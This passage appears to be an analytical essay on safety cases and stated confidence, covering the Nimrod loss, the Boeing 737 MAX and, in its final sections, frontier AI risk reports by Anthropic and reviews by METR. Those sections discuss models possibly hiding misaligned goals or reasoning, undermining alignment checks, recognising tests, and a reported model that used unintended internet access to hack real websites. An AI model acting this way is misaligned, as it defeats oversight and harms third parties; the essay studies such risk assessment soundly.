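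*The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the senior barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a pipe that carried hot air. A leak from a fuel coupling was the second most likely source. Modifications in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger. If the fuel did overflow, nothing had to break to cause the fire, because the valve that released the fuel and the pipe that ignited it both worked as designed. A high-confidence reliability figure for every component would not have revealed the problem.

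Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, completed the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case between 2001 and 2004, and a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third by 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes the errors in the finished safety case.

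| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither |
| The hot-air pipe operated only while the engines were starting | It operated routinely throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
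| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The last claim shows how far a stated probability can be from the truth. If the figure was meant to cover all the couplings on an aircraft, 30 leaks a year would require about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. Maintenance staff could have corrected this figure, and the crews could have corrected the claim about the hot-air pipe, but hardly anyone at the Nimrod's home base knew that the safety case existed.

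BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot-air pipe, number H73, was both. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not reveal how many hazards remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The ministry's team later graded H73 "tolerable".

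These organisations all believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, 30 years without a particular kind of accident gives only about an even chance of another 30 without one. Conditions had also changed, because the manufacturer added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989 and the air force had flown the Nimrod more heavily since the late 1990s.

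The safety case recorded doubt, as BAE Systems' reports marked the critical hazard as unresolved. This didn't help because the people who had to act on the reports did not read them properly. A probability for each claim might not have helped either, since the one for fuel leaks was so wrong. Asking the maintenance crews how often the couplings leaked would have been more useful.

Haddon-Cave thought many of these faults were general, though one disastrous example cannot show how common they are. His later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), listed a dozen shortcomings of military safety cases. He complained, for example, that consultants wrote them without ever having seen the aircraft, that they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and that auditors checked the process and not the substance. Many were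 also "self-fulfilling prophesies" that argued an aircraft was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. He still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

### Whether arguing for safety creates bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that safety cases by their nature encourage authors to overlook evidence of danger. In her view, reviewers tend to overlook it too, so they may not correct the error. She reports that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. She argued against regulating by safety case in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and summarised her argument on an engineering mailing list, in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014).

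Psychologists call this weakness confirmation bias. Nickerson explains that the term usually means selecting evidence one-sidedly without realising it, rather than deliberately building a case. The two problems need different remedies. By Haddon-Cave's account, BAE Systems deliberately concealed open hazards, which calls for sanctions or audits. An honest engineer who trusts a 30-year flying record needs someone to challenge that judgment.

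Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, objected in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014) that Leveson was using the term "confirmation bias" too broadly. He took it to mean acting on a belief and becoming surer of it as a result. Leveson replied that psychologists do not define it so narrowly, and Nickerson's account supports her. Ladkin agreed, though, that people may accept a safety case because it is long and honest people have put a great deal of work into it, and that this is also a bias.

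Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that confirmation bias is a real risk. *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, calls this criticism credible but rejects some others as based on false premises. There are three main proposals for dealing with confirmation bias.

Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case rules, argues in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that a capable regulator provides the challenge safety cases need. British nuclear regulation also requires independent confidence-building measures. The Nimrod had an independent adviser too, but the adviser did not read the reports, so reviewers need time and expertise as well as independence. Leveson doubts that every country would pay for that time and expertise. By her figures, Norway had about 100 highly qualified staff to oversee 105 offshore installations, while the United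 States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.

**Counter-arguments within the case.** Writing defeaters, the counter-arguments within a safety case, requires someone to look for what is wrong with it. A single participant reported that one organisation discovered 25 problems this way, which suggests that it can work. But an author who writes both the argument and the objections may choose objections that are easy to answer.

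Haddon-Cave came close to proposing a duty to argue the opposite, that a system is dangerous, when he recommended that the armed forces rename safety cases "Risk Cases" to make clear that they are about managing risk and not assuming safety. He also endorsed advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed. A new name alone won't change how people think. A stricter version would require a separate team to write the strongest case that the system is dangerous, and would require the decision-maker to read both cases. It would cost more, but the second team would gain nothing by assuming that the system was safe.

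Leveson prefers prescriptive rules based on past experience. Such rules leave an inspector less to interpret, which probably leaves less room for bias. But somebody still has to decide whether the rules suit a new system, and that decision may be biased. Inspectors using a checklist could also have missed the Nimrod's fire hazard if they checked only whether each part worked as designed.

Accident statistics don't show whether safety cases work better than prescriptive rules. Leveson points out that civil aviation, which relies on prescriptive rules, has one of the best safety records, and her 2011 paper said that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replies that she gave no source for the higher rates and that North Sea data do not support the claim. Drilling for oil and flying airliners also involve different dangers, so comparing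 their accident rates reveals little about how to regulate either.

### Whether stating confidence improves decisions

No study has shown that decisions improve when assessors state their confidence in each claim. There is little evidence even for safety cases as a whole. Wilkinson cites a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's offshore rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. But the review covered perceived benefits and disadvantages, and companies disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most other safety activities are effective either.

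Major accidents are too rare to show whether one way of stating confidence prevents more of them than another, but smaller questions are easier to answer. In the mailing-list discussion that Leveson took part in, Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested testing which errors reviewers tend to miss, whether an explicit argument helps them find weaknesses, and how much their reviews suffer when they are led to expect a safe system. He also suggested that people on opposite sides of such disputes design the experiments together, so that neither side can dismiss the results.

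An experiment on confidence could work in a similar way. Researchers would write several realistic safety cases and plant serious errors in some of them, such as relying on a fire suppression system that does not exist. They would randomly assign experienced reviewers to three groups. One group would give a single verdict on each case, another would give a probability for every claim, and the third would record its doubts about every claim. The researchers would measure how many planted errors each group found, how long it took, and how often it rejected a sound case. They would need the last measure because reviewers could avoid approving any dangerous system by rejecting every case.

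Such a study would need far more people than researchers have interviewed so far. Suppose half the reviewers who gave a single verdict found a certain error, and stating confidence claim by claim raised this to 70%. The researchers would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. The total of 186 is about ten times as many people as Diemert and colleagues interviewed.

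The experiment would also leave out part of what went wrong with the Nimrod. Reviewers who volunteer for a study will probably read the safety case, and they have no deadline to meet or customer to please. A regulator could test whether stated confidence changes decisions under those pressures by requiring it for randomly chosen projects, then comparing how often managers on those projects and on the others delayed approval or ordered more work.

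## How confidence in a claim is revised

An assessor accepts a claim on the evidence available at the time. Later the supplier may repair a fault, the operator may change how the plant runs, or the system may fail in service. The organisation that made the claim usually then has to decide whether the claim still deserves the same confidence, and the regulator can step in if the organisation does not act.

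### Faults found in checking

Suppose an independent team checks the finished program for the shutdown computer and finds 30 errors. British nuclear inspectors should not accept the program just because the supplier has corrected them all. ONR considers that a significant number of faults casts doubt on the quality of the production process and weakens the argument for the whole system. The operator must re-examine that process to establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, then repeat enough of the independent checks to show that the corrected system meets its safety requirements.

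A team that finds 30 errors has probably missed others, and correcting the 30 does not remove those. About three remain if the team catches nine errors in ten, and about 30 remain if it catches only half.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires the operator to analyse any later fault that may affect safety and report it to the regulator. The operator must consider whether the fault could disable several systems at once and whether it is relevant to other software on the plant, so one fault can lead to a review of claims about systems that have never failed.

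### How far one failure lowers confidence

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) covers how a failed test should change a reliability claim. The question came up in discussions about a reactor's protection system. The operator had offered to demonstrate a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 1,000 at 99% confidence, which takes 4,602 successful tests in a row. If a test failed, the operator would have to repair the fault, but it was less clear how many tests the repaired system should then pass.

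One proposal was to treat the repaired system as new and require another 4,602 successes. This looks strict because it gives no credit for the earlier successes, but it also ignores the failure. Littlewood and Wright instead count every test so far, starting from the belief that all pfds are equally likely. After one failure in *n* tests, confidence that the pfd is below *p* is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁺¹ − (*n* + 1)*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ

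The table applies this to a claim of 1 in 1,000.

| Test that fails | Confidence just before | Confidence just after | Further successes needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1% | Almost zero | 6,634 |
| 1,000th | 63% | 26% | 5,635 |
| 2,033rd | 87% | 60% | 4,602 |
| 4,602nd | 99% | 94.4% | 2,033 |

A failure on the last test raises the doubt from 1% to 5.6%, and the expected chance of failure on the next demand from about 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 2,300. With one failure, the system needs 6,635 tests in total, regardless of which test fails. A second failure raises the total to 8,402.

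Starting again from zero is therefore too lenient if the failure comes before the 2,033rd test. It also lets a poor system pass eventually, even if nobody repairs it. For example, a system with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 1% chance of passing on each attempt.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their rule is optimistic in another way, because it ignores the possibility that the repair introduces a new and serious fault. The earlier successes provide no evidence about such a fault. A cautious regulator could require a full 4,602 further successes or the number in the table, whichever is larger.

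### What failure-free service can add

Once a system is in use, each correct response to a real demand can count as another successful test. Engineers rely on this in "proven in use" arguments. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) explains that such arguments are needed when a product with a service history will be used in an environment other than the one its makers intended. The product may, for example, have met a different standard.

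A service record has to meet the same conditions as a statistical test. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, shows how easily it can fail to meet them. In some devices, a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode that suspends the safety function. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, the device will fail there despite its perfect record.

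Hidden dependencies can also undermine a claim. Ladkin describes a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

Ladkin also considers a client who has 100 million hours of failure-free operation for an operating system and wants to use the system for a SIL 3 function. By the arithmetic alone, about 46 million hours would be enough for 99% confidence. But an operating system's behavior can depend on what has happened since it started, so the natural unit to count is a whole run from start-up to shutdown. Few input sequences that long ever repeat, and the client cannot show that future runs will resemble past ones. Ladkin concludes that the argument is close to infeasible, although the annex to IEC 61508 describes this approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

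Reactor protection systems fit the mathematics better because they return to the same state after each demand, but real demands on them are rare.

A change of use resets the count because a pfd describes a system facing a particular mix of demands. A program that always fails during one kind of coolant leak will have a higher pfd at a plant where such leaks are more common.

A new version resets the count because any change to the code may add a fault. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software therefore requires the operator to record which version and configuration produced the data, and to show that the records include every fault significant to safety. Even with good records, it does not accept operating experience alone as justification for a safety system.

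Discarding all earlier evidence after a small change can be wasteful, and probabilists are trying to work out how much of it to keep. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example about self-driving vehicles. An assessor starts with 80% confidence in a claim and expects the new conditions to be easier, because adverse situations make up 9% of them instead of 14%. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, and it levels off as more are added. The limit depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including how the two sets of conditions compare, so a longer record from the old conditions cannot remove the remaining doubt.

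*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar methods for carrying evidence from one software version to the next. These methods rely on assumptions that the change was an improvement, or on earlier confidence that the software had no faults. "The change made nothing worse" is then a new claim that needs its own evidence.

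### Periodic safety review

Confidence can also decline without any failure, as equipment ages, standards improve and small modifications add up. British nuclear licences therefore include a condition, set out in ONR's *LC 15*, that requires operators to review their safety cases periodically and systematically. Inspectors look for short-term reviews (such as an annual review), a full review about every ten years, and an exceptional review after an incident. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), a guide it has since replaced, quotes a European directive that sets the same ten-year limit.

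In a full review, the operator compares the plant with current standards, examines ageing, incidents and modifications, and looks at least ten years ahead. It ranks shortfalls by their importance to safety and estimates the risk. Other licence conditions govern the response. If the review found that the shutdown computer's temperature sensors drift as they age, the operator could test them more often (condition 28), lower the temperature at which the reactor must shut down (condition 23) or replace the sensors (condition 22).

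A full review takes years. In ONR's indicative timetable, the operator has a plan two years before it submits the review, ONR confirms its view a year after submission, and the last improvements may take two more years. Operators must not wait for a review to deal with serious problems. If a review reveals a major shortfall, ONR expects the operator to act immediately, even if the review is unfinished. An operator that cannot make an adequate case for the whole of the next period must make an interim case and plan for a safe shutdown. ONR can order a review but rarely does.

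The review ends in a judgement about whether the facility is suitable for continued operation, so it may not show how far confidence in any particular claim has risen or fallen.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing changed a flight-control function on the 737 MAX during development but did not revise a claim on which the function's safety depended. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser on the tail. MCAS acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of the aircraft's two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. If the pilots corrected the movement with their trim switches and the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

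Boeing classified the severity of unintended MCAS activation as "major", two classes below "catastrophic", according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it at once and, if it continued, follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions.

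Boeing checked them in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate the causes, such as a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other warnings that such a fault would set off.

The classification depended on how the pilots reacted. If they could not be relied on, a false activation could destroy the aircraft and would count as catastrophic. FAA rules do not allow a single failure, such as one bad sensor, to cause a catastrophe.

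Boeing first designed MCAS for moderately high speeds, then decided in March 2016 to extend it to low speeds to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall. Pilots tried the revised version in a simulator, and the hazard classification stayed at "major". Boeing reviewed the classification but did not properly test the assumption behind it.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from several countries' aviation authorities, examined the aircraft's certification. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that nobody had adequately reviewed, updated or validated the design assumptions as MCAS changed. The hazard and safety assessments had not consistently kept up with the design, and nobody had identified the extra work for the crew. Boeing had also reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without adequately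 checking whether they still applied, which is the same mistake as relying on a service record from a different use. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

In October 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees too high. The crew received several warnings while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. They eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October, a different crew faced the same fault. MCAS acted more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

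The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that required operators to add runaway-stabiliser procedures for these conditions to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. The flight data suggest the crew did use the switches that cut off the electric trim, but the nose was already so far down that they had to keep pulling back to stay level.

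Boeing and the FAA should have reopened the claim that pilots would promptly recognise and counter a false MCAS activation, whatever its cause. The March 2016 revision was a good reason to do so, and the first crash was a much stronger one. The directive issued after that crash gave pilots better instructions but still depended on the claim. The NTSB later called for better ways to validate assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.

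The emphasis moved to the design only after the second crash. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as its first two safety issues. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) came from an independent team that evaluated the redesign.

### Updating a number, reopening a doubt or issuing a directive

A probabilist would have treated each flight as evidence about the pilots. Suppose an assessor was 99% confident that pilots would respond as assumed 99% of the time, and thought that otherwise they would do so only half the time. One unexpected response is 50 times as likely if the claim is wrong, so confidence falls to 66%. A second reduces it to about 4%. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on both Lion Air flights, and on the Ethiopian one, did not match Boeing's assumptions. On these invented figures, the evidence from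 Lion Air was enough to withdraw the claim four months before the second crash. (The calculation would be too harsh if other crews had dealt with the same fault as expected and nobody had recorded it.)

In practice there was no figure to update, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew errors.

Engineers can record a doubt about a claim without waiting for data from service, so they could have acted earlier. In 2016, someone could have attached a defeater to the claim about pilots: "A faulty sensor will set off other warnings, and these may distract the crew." In Assurance 2.0, the "major" classification and every claim that rested on it would then have stayed unsupported until someone resolved the doubt. Boeing told the NTSB that it used the same assumptions about pilots for flight controls on all its models, so the defeater would have applied to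 other aircraft too. But someone has to think of the objection and feel free to write it down. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted reports of undue pressure on the Boeing staff who did certification work on the FAA's behalf.

A directive has legal force, unlike a lower probability or a recorded doubt. The FAA issued its directive nine days after the first crash, and it applied to every 737 MAX under the agency's authority. But a directive changes a product or a procedure and leaves the argument for safety unstated, so it is harder to see which other claims depend on the assumption that has just failed.

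### Safety cases linked to operating data

Operators could revise claims sooner if they connected them directly to data from service. This data can also help control how quickly a new system is deployed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys self-driving vehicles in stages. This limits the risk early on, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next. Such schemes need conservative predictions about long periods, and Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

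For components that use machine learning, *CUBICS* (2026) proposes combining Bayesian statistics with subjective logic to update confidence separately for different situations. A camera system's good record in daylight, for example, should not raise confidence in its performance at night.

These are mostly methods and worked examples. Published results from safety cases that run on live data are hard to find, and so are accounts of anyone withdrawing a claim because of such data.

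An automatic link is also risky because confidence rises whenever the monitoring misses a problem. Suppose a system has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and its monitor detects only one failure in ten. There is about a 63% chance that 4,602 demands will pass without a recorded failure. If they do, the safety case would show 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. An operator would need a separate check on the monitor, just as testers need evidence that their oracle is sound.

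Data may be more useful for testing the assumptions in a safety case than for raising its reliability figures. On the Nimrod, a simple count of fuel leaks would have exposed the error in its safety case within weeks. The Lion Air aircraft's flight recorder had captured the false sensor reading and the repeated MCAS commands on the flight before the crash. Someone would have had to read this evidence between the two flights, recognise which claim it contradicted and have the authority to ground the aircraft.

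## What risk ratings for frontier AI say about their own confidence

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, release new ones every few months, so they have to reassess their safety claims far more often than a nuclear operator does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish ratings of how dangerous their systems are or could become. Littlewood and his colleagues would attach a probability that each rating is right, but the companies don't. Anthropic mostly expresses uncertainty in words such as "very unlikely", while OpenAI and Google DeepMind build it into their rules for when to take precautions.

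### Anthropic's first sabotage rating

In a pilot report in October 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its AI model Claude Opus 4 would act on its own, against the company's intentions, in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) called this "sabotage risk" and rated it "very low, but not completely negligible".

Anthropic supported the rating with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic said it was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. The report thus gave a level of risk and, separately, a level of confidence in two of the main reasons for it. Because Anthropic did not think these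 reasons were enough, it also examined nine specific ways sabotage could happen, which it called pathways.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, gave each claim separate grades for whether Anthropic provided enough information, whether its reasoning was sound and whether METR agreed. METR agreed with the overall rating and with Anthropic's view of all nine pathways, but only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It thought Opus 4 might be able to do simple misaligned reasoning without making it obvious. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the overall rating, but METR still agreed with it.

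METR also asked Anthropic to identify any evidence that, if wrong, would change the conclusion. Without this, readers can't tell from a list of supporting evidence which doubts matter.

### Agreeing with a rating while doubting a claim beneath it

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with the rating but was less sure of the claims supporting it. The "alignment assessment" in the table is Anthropic's set of checks on whether a model behaves as intended.

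| Anthropic's claim, shortened | METR's grade for the reasoning | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained by current methods are "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
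| The model's limited abilities, together with safeguards, make ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Agree |
| Overall, the risk is "very low but not negligible" | Significant issues | Agree |

METR accepted that the assessment had found no dangerous goals, but was uncertain whether it would have found any that existed. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction between "something measured" and "something useful".

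The same doubt affected other parts of the report. METR fully agreed with Anthropic about five of the eight pathways and mostly agreed about the other three, which all relied on the alignment assessment. Anyone who treated those three as independent claims would underestimate the chance that all of them were wrong.

METR also objected to the evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had thought this likely and two had thought it already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

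METR agreed with the overall rating, but wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. By Littlewood and Strigini's reasoning, after a few weeks without an incident, the chance of a few more is only about even. An incident-free few weeks is also weak evidence about sabotage, because its effects might not appear until much later.

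METR's grades show where an argument is weak, but not how METR got from "uncertain" about a central claim to "agree" about the argument as a whole. METR may have thought the model's limited abilities and the safeguards were enough without the doubtful claim, but the grades come with no rule for combining them into an overall grade.

A review can also reject the argument for a rating without proposing a different one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covered sabotage and other dangers, including the possibility that AI could automate research and development (R&D) too quickly for society to cope with the results. According to METR (2026), Anthropic's position was that the catastrophic risk from this was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

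### How "very low" became "low"

Anthropic's rating for sabotage and similar dangers stayed at "very low" through several models, then rose in August 2026.

| Date | Model | Rating | How Anthropic qualified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low | "Not completely negligible"; moderately confident in two supporting claims |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low | "Not negligible" |
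| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low | Higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low | The summary first gave "low" by mistake |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Raised because of greater uncertainty |

(Anthropic changed the name and definition of the danger during this period, so the ratings are not exactly comparable.)

In April, Anthropic thought the risk had risen but kept the same grade, so a reader who saw only the grade would have missed the change. Anthropic included a section on observations that could change its assessment, which gives later reviewers something specific to look for. It also concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. In a post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, questioned how far the alignment assessment could support such a conclusion.

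Anthropic (2026) corrected the June summary from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section. Before the correction, a reader could see that the two disagreed, but had no definition of either grade to help decide which was right.

In August, Anthropic argued that its claims still supported a risk rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that recent cybersecurity incidents were the reason. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice if a model behaved dangerously, because it discovered the incidents only in a later review. In 141,006 evaluation runs, a model had internet access that Anthropic had not intended, and in three cases it hacked real websites.

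Raising a risk rating because of doubt is reasonable, since even a small chance that a claim is wrong can outweigh the risk it describes. But a single grade cannot show whether the danger has grown or the evidence has weakened. A more dangerous model might need tighter safeguards, while weaker evidence might call for better tests. Anthropic explained its reasons in the text, but someone who reads only the "low" rating can't tell whether danger or doubt raised it.

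A rating can also turn out to have been wrong from the start. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in an August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not covered 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. In the same part of the report, Anthropic changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low". The gap resembles an error in the Nimrod safety case, which stated that an area of the aircraft had fire protection when it did not.

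### The claims beneath the August rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the most explicit structure of the series. Anthropic divided misalignment into kinds it already knew about and kinds it might have missed. It then divided the unknown kinds into "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. The risk from each of the three is:

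risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Adding the three results gives the total for the pathways the report covers. Anthropic has no numbers to put into this formula, so it argues in words that the factors are small.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It occurs, but the expected harm is "low" | "Likely" to mitigate the harm |
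| Unknown and pervasive | "Very unlikely"; no separate estimate of the harm | "Somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is "low", but Anthropic is less confident of this than of the claim about pervasive misalignment | "Likely" to mitigate the harm |

In the last row, Anthropic states its confidence in a specific claim, which few published ratings include. But it says only that it is less confident in that claim than in another.

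Elsewhere, the same words have to express both likelihood and confidence. The claim that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each support a rating of "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately misaligned models and a study of how Anthropic trained the new models each support "somewhat unlikely". Four fairly weak lines of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone, but only if they don't share the same weakness.

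Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four lines are independent, multiplying the doubts gives a combined doubt of about 0.5%. If the same mistake could undermine all four, the combined doubt might still be 20%, about 40 times as much. Several of the lines depend on the same claim, Anthropic's first, which is that its models are unlikely to be able to deliberately undermine the checks on them. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

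Readers also have to guess what the ratings mean. Mowshowitz doesn't think there is a strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, defines "very unlikely" as a probability of 0 to 10% and has a separate scale for confidence in a finding.

Mowshowitz also noticed that Anthropic's overall risk rating could not have been "very low" if it uses the same scale as the ratings for individual risks. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and total risk cannot be lower than the risk from one of its parts.

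Anthropic lists four limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It doesn't grade these doubts as Bloomfield and Rushby would, so it is hard to tell which could change the rating.

### A rating with less confidence behind it

Anthropic separated risk from confidence more clearly in its August section on automated R&D. It again concluded that its models could not yet replace its research staff, but according to Axios, it was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports. It explained that its most concrete tests could no longer measure improvements in the models.

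In one newer test, models try to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of them, while Anthropic would expect roughly 85% from a model able to replace its research staff. With a result like this, an outsider can check how far a claim is from failing, though someone still has to justify the 85% figure.

Anthropic also has an early warning threshold, which a model crosses if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic believed that AI had sped up progress by less than this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. A model can cross the threshold while the risk is still low, because Anthropic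 designed it to give warning before the danger arrives. The disagreement about the threshold may matter more to a regulator than the agreement about the risk, since crossing the threshold is meant to bring stronger safeguards.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly rate what a model can do, and the rating determines which safeguards the model needs. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), "High" means a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" means it could create unprecedented new ones.

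When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the system as High for biological and chemical dangers, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The rating therefore meant that OpenAI could not rule out this ability, and the company applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Similarly, according to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity.

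Under this rule, doubt leads to more caution, much as it does under the British nuclear regulator's confidence requirement. But "cannot rule out" could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. A "High" rating may also mean either that OpenAI has shown that the model has the ability or that OpenAI could not rule it out. To find out which, a reader has to consult the system card, the document OpenAI publishes with a model.

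Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company also sets lower alert thresholds to give itself time to respond before a model reaches the critical level. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company found that the model had passed the alert threshold for one cybersecurity level but had not reached the level itself. It supported this finding with claims about the model's performance on cybersecurity tasks.

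The gap between the two thresholds is a safety margin in case a model improves faster than expected or a test slightly underestimates it. The gap doesn't show how confident Google DeepMind is that the model is below the critical level, because that confidence depends on how often, and by how much, its tests underestimate a model's abilities.

### What the law requires

No law described here requires a developer to give a probability that its rating is right. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a statement of confidence. Developers can choose to sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to leave a safety margin that allows for uncertainty about the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. They must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe foreseeable conditions in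 which that justification would no longer hold. A developer that did this thoroughly would record potential defeaters, but it could still express its confidence entirely in words.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The law could therefore penalise a developer for presenting weak evidence as strong, but it sets no standard for stating uncertainty.

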